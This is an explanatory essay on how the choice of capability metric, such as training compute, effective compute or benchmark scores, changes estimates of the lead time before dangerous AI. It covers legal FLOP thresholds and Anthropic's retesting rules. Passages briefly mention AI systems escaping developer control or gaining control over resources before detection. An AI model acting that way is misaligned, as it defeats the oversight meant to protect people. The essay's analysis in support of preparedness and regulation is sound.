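# How the choice of capability metric changes estimates of the time left before dangerous AI

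## How a capability scale becomes an estimate in months

A capability metric is a number that people use to compare AI systems and track their improvement. Some metrics measure what a developer put into a system, chiefly computation, and others measure how well the finished system did on tests. Governments have used these metrics in laws, AI companies have used them in safety policies, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters also use them to estimate how much time people would have to react. Some researchers expect the problems that could make very advanced AI dangerous to appear first in weaker systems, which people can still study and correct. How much that helps depends on how soon the dangerous systems follow.

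The *lead time* is the calendar time between a *warning point*, the capability level at which a problem first becomes detectable, and a *danger point*, the level at which AI could cause a catastrophe that people could not stop. Nobody knows when a future model will reach either level, so estimating the lead time in months requires placing both points on a scale and estimating how fast AI is moving along it.

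People want to know how much time is left because a response takes time. Someone has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found weaknesses at each stage. It found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that containment may fail outright if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A lead time of three years allows time for legislation, whereas three months allows little beyond what people have already prepared.

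Research on "takeoff speed" already studies a closely related quantity. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. According to the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, which that piece summarizes, a faster takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of risk and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, which Davidson expects to be especially valuable.

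### The formula and its three terms

Davidson's basic arithmetic is that of a journey, distance divided by average speed, and it carries over directly:

lead time = (danger point − warning point) / rate of progress

If the two points lie 30 units apart and the best models gain 10 units a year, the lead time is three years. Many forecasts that give a date use this kind of calculation. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes the usual procedure as selecting an indicator, estimating its rate of change, and solving for the date when it crosses a threshold.

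The arithmetic works only if all three terms are measured on the same scale, and each of them changes when the scale does. A regulator who tracks computation will set the warning point at an amount of computation, while a laboratory that runs tests will set it at a score, and different models may well reach the two thresholds. The danger point is harder to set because nobody has observed it. Davidson thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity for good, so his endpoint is close to a danger point. His starting point of 20% is, by his own account, fairly arbitrary, and moving it would change the estimate even if nothing about AI had changed. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach a starting point of 5%, whereas by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

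With a badly chosen scale, the warning can even come after the danger point. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues this about economic growth, which several forecasters had used to measure AI progress. He argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that this could come years before AI speeds up the world economy. His historical parallel is European colonial conquest, much of which was complete by 1700, well before world output began to accelerate. Anyone relying on growth figures for a warning would then get it after the point of no return, so their lead time would be negative.

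### Inputs and performance

Forecasters and policymakers now mostly use scales closer to the AI systems. Two of these measure inputs. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. *Effective compute* adjusts that number for better algorithms by estimating how many FLOP the same result would have needed with older methods. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

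Three other scales measure performance. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. A *benchmark index*, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. An *Elo-style rating*, like those used in chess, is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

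A developer can know input figures before a model exists, or at least before anyone has tested it, but Costa stresses that they don't measure capability by themselves. Translating between the two groups is hard because the public record seldom has both numbers for the same model. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, the organisation that publishes those measurements. None of the 35 models with openly available weights had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones lacked a compute estimate. So one source's warning point in FLOP can't be subtracted directly from another's danger point in hours of work.

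### Ordinal and interval scales

Subtraction also requires an *interval scale*, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers leave them just as useful. An *ordinal scale* records only order, like the hardness scale for minerals, so any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed. An interval scale allows only a new unit and a new zero, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. By Stevens's quick test, a scale that still serves its purpose after all its values are squared or cubed is not an interval scale.

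On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 70 to 80. Equal gaps in exam marks, though, can take very different amounts of work to close. A pupil may get from 40 to 50 with a weekend's revision but need a year to get from 85 to 95. Replacing some easy questions with hard ones would change both gaps, but might not change the ranking of the class.

This matters far more for trends than for rankings, as an example from education research shows. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) looked at American reading tests on which the gap between black and white pupils appeared to widen over the first years of school. In one of their two data sets, it grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. They then rescaled the scores without changing their order. Some rescalings removed the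 growth in the gap, and others doubled it. They pointed out that a test can show that pupils have mastered one, two or three skills without giving any reason to think the skills are equally valuable. One remedy they discuss is to tie scores to an outcome people care about, such as later earnings.

The same thing happens with AI models. In an invented example, a developer releases five models, one every six months. One tester scores them on scale X, and another uses scale Y, which relabels each X score as 2^(X/10).

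| Model | Month of release | Score on X | Gain on X | Score on Y | Gain on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | – | 2 | – |
| B | 6 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 30 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 18 | 40 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| E | 24 | 50 | 10 | 32 | 16 |

Both columns rank the models in the same order. Progress on X is steady, while each gain on Y is twice the one before, so a chart of Y would bend sharply upwards. In this example, model E marks the warning point, and the danger point is 80 on X, or 256 on Y. The tester using X divides the remaining 30 points by 10 points per half-year and gets 18 months. The tester using Y has 224 points left, which would take seven years at the latest rate of 16 points per half-year, or about fifteen years at the average rate since model A.

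A more careful tester would notice that Y doubles every six months, count three doublings from 32 to 256, and arrive at 18 months after all. So Y is not at fault. If the rate of progress v(s) may vary with the level s, the exact lead time is

∫ ds / v(s), taken from the warning point to the danger point,

and a smooth order-preserving change of scale stretches ds and v(s) by the same factor, which cancels. That is as it should be, since the time between two events can't depend on anyone's units for capability. The cancellation breaks down when someone puts a single constant rate in place of v(s), because a rate that is constant on X is not constant on Y. Whoever uses the simple formula is therefore betting that progress will stay steady on the scale they happened to choose.

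### Two ways to go wrong

Treating equal steps on a scale as equal gains in capability can lead to a misreading of past progress, and counting in model generations encourages this mistake. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* started from a central estimate that transformative AI would take about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training compute than GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had covered about two orders of magnitude, which left five "GPT-sized jumps" to go, although the commenter's own guess was two. The arithmetic works for compute, but it applies to ability only if each further hundredfold increase in compute improves ability as much as the last one did, which can't be determined from the compute figures. It remains disputed whether any existing scale measures AI capability in equal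 intervals.

Even on a perfect interval scale, an estimate can also be wrong because it assumes that AI will cover the remaining distance at the past rate. Davidson's 2023 estimates illustrate this. He held the distance fixed at four orders of magnitude of effective compute and varied only his model of the speed. In his simplest model, growth starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to about 0.4 once developers can no longer devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. The average is about 0.5 a year, so covering the distance takes eight years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gave about twelve years. When he let AI take over part of the research that improves AI, the estimate dropped to about five. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, puts the effect of that automation at a factor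 of about 2.5.

The distance is also uncertain. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, which would take two to sixteen years to cover at half an order of magnitude a year.

Assuming a constant rate also causes problems for treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that both stop advancing their AI capabilities, so the gap between leader and follower (the formula's numerator) stays fixed. Compute keeps growing during the pause even if both sides comply. A follower that broke the agreement late would therefore have more compute and close the gap at a faster rate (the denominator). A response time that was adequate when the countries signed can thus become too slow, and the paper's remedies include a response standard that changes with the date.

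### The GPT-4 to GPT-5 step

Comparing real scales requires a period of progress with known dates that all of them can measure, and the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is convenient. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to AP's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* (2025), and announced GPT-5 about 29 months later, on August 7, 2025, in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work*. GPT-5 drew on advances that OpenAI had released in between, including a series of models for step-by-step reasoning, so the progress came in several smaller steps.

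With the calendar time fixed, a scale's reading of the step gives its past rate of progress, and the formula becomes

lead time = (distance from warning point to danger point / size of the GPT-4 to GPT-5 step) × 29 months

for anyone willing to assume that the rate will hold. If a warning point and a danger point lie two such steps apart on one scale, the lead time is 58 months. If the same two points lie half a step apart on another, it is between 14 and 15.

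## Training compute: the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used training compute to separate the most advanced AI models from the rest. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, because chips run below their rated speed during training.

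One way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Another is to use the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By this rule, a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers can do this calculation before training starts.

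People disagree about which stages of training to count. In *pre-training*, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, developers refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage and because developers fine-tune the same model many times. A recital of the EU's AI Act favours counting all compute used before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data.

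### The thresholds and their status

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the lowest general threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act.

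President Biden's executive order 14110, of October 2023, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above the relevant threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the finished model from theft, and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 figure.

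California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers of these models must publish a short transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect in 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

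New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of a frontier model. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

These thresholds can mark, at most, the start of a lead time. They set the level of compute at which scrutiny begins, but a problem may first become detectable well above or below that level. The end of the lead time, a catastrophe, has no FLOP figure. SB 53 describes a catastrophe by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident in which a model escapes its developer's control, and nobody knows how much compute such a model would need.

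### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler's case starts from a chain of correlations. Researchers have found regularities in past models, called *scaling laws*, in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, partly because they are more useful to criminals and partly because more people will rely on them. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

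The practical advantages of a compute threshold are stronger. A regulator can learn before a training run begins that it will cross 10^26 operations, which is impossible with a test score. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model. A compute threshold is also harder to evade. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a worse model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic estimate is that renting the chips for a final training run in 2024 cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26.

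Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an "initial filter" for identifying which models regulators should examine. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society. Like the user count, the compute threshold is not meant to mark the exact point at which danger begins, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that a model becomes dangerous on reaching 10^26 operations.

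### From a factor of ten to months

Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010, a doubling time of six months. In 2025 Epoch AI gave a rate of four to five times a year for pre-training at the frontier, meaning among the most advanced models of the day. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a tenfold increase takes

12 × log(10) / log(g) months,

which is 20 months at fourfold growth and 17 at fivefold. So the European threshold comes about 18 months before the American one. The position in July 2024 was consistent with a gap of that kind. Public estimates put a handful of models, GPT-4 among them, above 10^25, and no developer had officially reported one above 10^26.

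Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold at about a tenth of the level that seems necessary, in case developers later find ways to make a model more capable after pre-training. By the same conversion, scrutiny would then start about 18 months earlier. A regulator who wants to catch only frontier models must instead raise the threshold tenfold every 18 months. Heim and Koessler think the EU may have to do this, because the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep changing.

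All of this assumes the growth rate has held. There is too little public data to check this for 2026, since Costa's audit, which stops at August 12, 2026, has no compute estimate for any closed model released that year in its sample.

### What the count misses

Converting a compute threshold into months helps estimate when AI will become dangerous only if compute keeps tracking ability. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that this link has been weakening. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers have since come to depend on other methods. Some of these greatly improve ability with few operations, and some use compute that no regulator counts.

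Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a large capability gain from little extra compute. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version that had learned to reason step by step. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Frontier compute multiplies by four to five each year, which means it grows by a tenth in about three weeks, so the gain looks like no more than about three weeks of ordinary progress when measured in FLOP.

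That comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1-high also used more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because the scores come from the same model at different points in its training. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, an increase equal to roughly six weeks' growth in training compute.

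A law can include reinforcement learning in the total, as California's does, but a plain sum still gives each operation the same weight. The mix of pre-training and reinforcement learning is also changing fast. Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in four to seven months. Its growth would soon have to slow, because it would already use half of the training compute.

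*Distillation* also distorts the count, because regulators usually count only the training of the small "student" model and not that of the large "teacher" it learns to imitate. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Measured by FLOP, it would seem more than two years behind a model it nearly equals. Distillation is ordinary practice among leading developers. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

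Artificial training data raises a similar difficulty, because the compute used to generate it runs one model but improves another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. The EU counts this compute toward its threshold, but Biden's order did not. Epoch found that regulators also leave out *reward models*, which are separate models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

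A model can also become more capable after training if it is given more compute to answer each question, a web browser or a place to run code. None of these adds to its training compute. OpenAI's o3, for example, did much better with tools than without them. A model's abilities can therefore rise after a regulator has recorded its FLOP count, without changing that count.

Heim and Koessler knew about much of this in 2024. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which equals one to two years of progress at the growth rates above.

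### Replies and repairs

Epoch does not conclude that governments should give up on compute, since it expects the developers that spend the most to keep producing the most capable models. A regulator who only needs to find those models can tolerate considerable error. Heim and Koessler similarly expected post-training to keep improving models, but not to make a model more capable than rivals pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, especially as some of the techniques work better on larger models.

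These replies are fairly persuasive when the threshold is used as a filter, which needs only a rough ranking of models. They give less support for using FLOP to estimate lead time, which requires knowing how far apart models are. The examples of o1 and DistilBERT show that FLOP can misjudge that distance badly in both directions. Epoch warns that even the ranking may become unreliable, because the compute regulators count may stop identifying the leading models if it becomes a shrinking part of what makes models capable. One of Heim and Koessler's arguments also looks weaker now. They thought it hardly mattered whether regulators counted fine-tuning, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and, except in one small robotics model, never more than 14%, but R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 20%.

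The simplest fix is to change the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether to lower it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, or raise it, because cheaper chips bring more small developers above a fixed line. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three. Epoch doubts that a new number would be enough, since nobody yet understands how much each of the newer methods contributes.

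Another repair is to extend the law to models distilled from a frontier model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's legislature tried this in 2025, with a bill that covered such models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act has no such clause. On a plain reading, a student model trained from scratch with less than 10^26 operations is now outside the definition in both states, however large its teacher. The company that trained the teacher would still have duties as a frontier developer, but a different company that distilled the student from it might have none.

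Regulators can also rely less on the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with capability tests or the number of users, and Epoch adds the option of regulating companies instead of individual models. California's revenue test already partly does this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies such policies should cover among the choices California still faces in putting the law into practice. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" is meant literally, those standards would apply both above and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

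### Missing figures and the GPT-4 to GPT-5 step

Developers can easily measure the compute they use, but it is hard for anyone else to find out. Most of the closed systems in Costa's sample lacked a compute estimate, while every open-weight system had one. The missing estimates therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose, and Costa warns against treating them as random. The sample covers only a selection of systems, and the seven with both a compute estimate and a time horizon are bunched together in time. They give outsiders a weak basis for a general rule connecting compute to ability.

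The state laws add little public information about training compute. A model's compute determines whether California's and New York's rules apply to it, but developers don't have to publish the figure. The facts they must publish include the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

Data is also lacking for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because OpenAI has not published a FLOP count for either model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP, and anyone estimating GPT-5 has to guess how much compute went into its reasoning training. Epoch's method adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting them. It leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so it would undercount the total even if OpenAI disclosed figures for both stages.

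One way to estimate the missing figure is to assume that training compute grew from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at the general trend rate. Growth of four to five times a year multiplies compute by about 30 to 50 over the 29 months between them. But the trend describes the largest training runs, and GPT-5 may not have been one of them, particularly if much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning. The table shows how long a tenfold gap would take to close if progress continued at the pace of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first two ratios are illustrative only.

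| Assumed ratio of GPT-5's compute to GPT-4's | Size of the step in orders of magnitude | Time to cover a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 61 months |
| 10 | 1.00 | 29 months |
| 30 (trend at fourfold growth) | 1.48 | 20 months |
| 50 (trend at fivefold growth) | 1.70 | 17 months |

Every row covers the same tenfold increase, from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the American threshold of 10^26, but the estimated time ranges from under a year and a half to just over five years. A smaller increase in training compute gives a longer estimate, even if the increase was small only because OpenAI had found ways to make the model more capable with less compute.

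## Effective compute: Anthropic's rule to retest after a fourfold increase

Effective compute, the count of training operations adjusted for better algorithms, is a product,

E = A × C,

where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithms, which equals 1 in some baseline year. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and methods from the baseline year would have needed 10^26 FLOP for the same result, then A is 10 and the model's effective compute is 10^26.

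To estimate A, researchers choose a score s and compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach it:

A = (compute needed with baseline methods) / (compute needed with new methods).

The score s can be a test result or the error in predicting text, which falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. Measuring the numerator directly would require training a huge model with old methods, which researchers rarely do. They can instead train smaller models with those methods, fit a curve to the results and extend it until it reaches s. The estimate depends on s, the baseline and whether the curve keeps its shape at larger scales.

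Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold.

### The rule and its buffer

In its first safety policy, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run (Anthropic, 2023). It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a test showed warning signs and the matching protections weren't ready, the company would pause training.

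Between two tests, a model might pass the level that worried Anthropic, so the company aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of that level's effective compute. A model that falls just short of triggering the warning has at most four times as much effective compute by the next test, so it is still below the level of concern by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That level marked where the company wanted stronger protections, for instance against theft of the model, and was not a danger point in the full sense.

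In the 2023 version, Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as the error in predicting text. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), specifies that a K-fold increase means a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks by as much as if the company had trained the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. Effective compute is therefore expressed in units of compute but measured by performance, so nobody can measure it before training has begun.

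Unlike the legal thresholds, the rule also had no fixed cutoff. Each fourfold step started from the last model that had gone through full testing, so the rule didn't go out of date as models grew. Reaching the multiple only required the company to do a separate assessment of whether the model was close to a dangerous ability, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons.

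In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

### The fourfold step in months

If training compute grows by a factor c each year and software by a factor a, a fourfold step takes

12 × log(4) / log(a × c) months.

The table uses 4.5 for c, near the middle of the recent estimates.

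| Yearly software factor | Yearly growth of effective compute | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 4.5-fold | 11 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 13.5-fold | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 45-fold | 4 months | 6 months |

Anthropic's own rough estimate of growth between 2018 and 2024 was about 35-fold a year. This is the product of yearly factors of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and, by an informal estimate, 3 for improvements after pre-training. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little under five months. The remaining factor of 1.5 in the original buffer would last about six weeks, not much longer than the month Anthropic later allowed for testing and a decision.

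However, Anthropic included the informal factor of 3 when it estimated how fast effective compute had grown, although its definition of effective compute for the fourfold rule covers only the pretrained model. Without that factor, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year and takes almost seven months to increase fourfold. On Anthropic's figures, the three-month limit would therefore usually have required a test long before the fourfold rule did.

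### Why estimates of software progress disagree

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects four estimates of how fast algorithms improve at a fixed level of performance. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the time effective compute takes to grow fourfold, again assuming that compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| What researchers held fixed | Yearly software factor | Confidence interval | Fourfold step |
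|---|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA Diamond, using the price of running open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) | 6.2 months |
| Performance of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 6.7 months |
| Performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) | 6.9 months |
| Performance of retrained older designs, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 | none reported | 10.4 months |

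Economists often compare such rates by their natural logarithms, which here range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, a disagreement of about an order of magnitude.

The estimates differ partly because the first concerns running a finished model, while the others concern training one. The two are connected, because a developer can use more compute in training to get a model that needs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the compute for running a model about tenfold. Raw prices are an even worse guide to progress in algorithms, because they also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by anything from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The 3.2 in the table is corrected for hardware, and it is based on a small number of open models over about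 a year and a half.

The lowest estimate is lower because it excludes gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 over eleven years is about 9% a year. The whole gain is about 2.2-fold a year, not far from the other estimates. The researchers therefore agree fairly well on how much less compute a given result came to require at the frontier. It is still unclear how much of that reduction would have happened without larger training runs.

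The formula E = A × C treats algorithms and compute as separate contributions, but if an innovation reduces the compute needed twofold in a small run and tenfold in a large one, A has no single value. Estimates of A from small experiments will understate progress at the frontier, while those made at the frontier will credit algorithms with some progress that also required more compute.

While training compute keeps growing, the choice of software estimate has a moderate effect on when the next retest is due, because compute growth alone produces a fourfold increase in 11 months. If compute stopped growing, the same increase would take 14 months if software improved 3.2-fold a year, and about 16 years if it improved 1.09-fold a year. A government that wanted to slow AI down by limiting training compute would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

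Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight and each of the others a sixth, which comes to about 2.5-fold a year. The weights reflect the paper's focus on the cost of running AI researchers, so the result isn't quite the A of a training run. Another estimate in the paper, which Whitfill and colleagues made while forecasting time horizons, is 3.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that interval, even with steady growth in compute, effective compute could take between three and eight months to increase fourfold.

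### Compute-equivalent gain

A model can also move along the scale after training. In 2023 Davidson and three co-authors proposed measuring this by the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement in score. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP does as well with a web browser as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP does without one, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

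They applied the unit to published results on tools, prompting methods, programs that call a model repeatedly, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. On the relevant benchmark, most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. One such technique could therefore improve a model more than a fourfold increase in effective compute would, days after the model had passed its tests, and someone outside the developer could apply it.

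The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have trained many of these habits into their models. The gains also depended on the task. A calculator can improve a model's arithmetic as much as a large increase in training compute would, but it doesn't help with translation, so an improved model may not have a single effective compute value. Multiplying the gains from two techniques may also overstate their combined effect, because both may correct the same weakness.

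In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic measured such improvements by time. It required a full assessment once six months' worth of them had accumulated, explaining that it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. It also tried to leave some margin for improvements that outsiders might make to a stolen model, but conceded that these were very hard to estimate.

### From multiples to judgement

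Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after about a year. In October 2024, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The new version of the policy removed the buffer but kept the fourfold step. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

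At the time, Anthropic thought there was minimal risk in doing without a precise buffer, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. If they do, a dangerous ability could appear within a single fourfold step, and tests before and after that step would not give a warning in time.

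Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, contains no fixed multiple for retesting. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

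Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to explain acceleration. In 2025 the company set its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at two years of progress in one year, or 35² ≈ 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. The 2026 version refers to the rate of progress in overall capabilities and uses effective compute only in an example, in which ninefold growth a year becomes 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build.

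Other companies have also moved away from multiples. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, one of twelve compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has no sixfold trigger for new risk assessments. The company assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a "material increase in performance". Microsoft checks its models at least every six months. Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, the South Korean internet company Naver stayed closest to the old rule. It tests quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and accepts the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies define the triggers for lighter tests by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things.

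This change becomes riskier if progress speeds up. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute grows sixfold in six months. If the rate of progress doubled, it would grow 35-fold between six-monthly tests, whereas the old fourfold rule would require a test about every ten weeks. The company would then depend on its staff to recognise a "significantly more capable" model in time. However, the fourfold rule relied on measuring effective compute, and Anthropic never settled on a method for that. With a regular date, outsiders can at least check whether the company tested on time.

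### Davidson's effective-compute gap

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also uses effective compute, but to measure a much larger gap. It ranks cognitive tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. The gap is the ratio between the level needed for 20% of tasks and the level needed for all of them. In the model, a developer can close it with more chips, better algorithms or any mix of the two.

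The table shows how long it would take, at different rates, to cross his central gap of four orders of magnitude and the gaps at the two ends of his range. The first row uses the average rate in his simplest model, and the other rows use the growth rates from the fourfold rule.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Gap of 1 order of magnitude | Gap of 4 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 2.0 years | 8.0 years | 16 years |
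| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 6.1 years | 12 years |
| 13.5-fold | 0.9 years | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 45-fold | 0.6 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |

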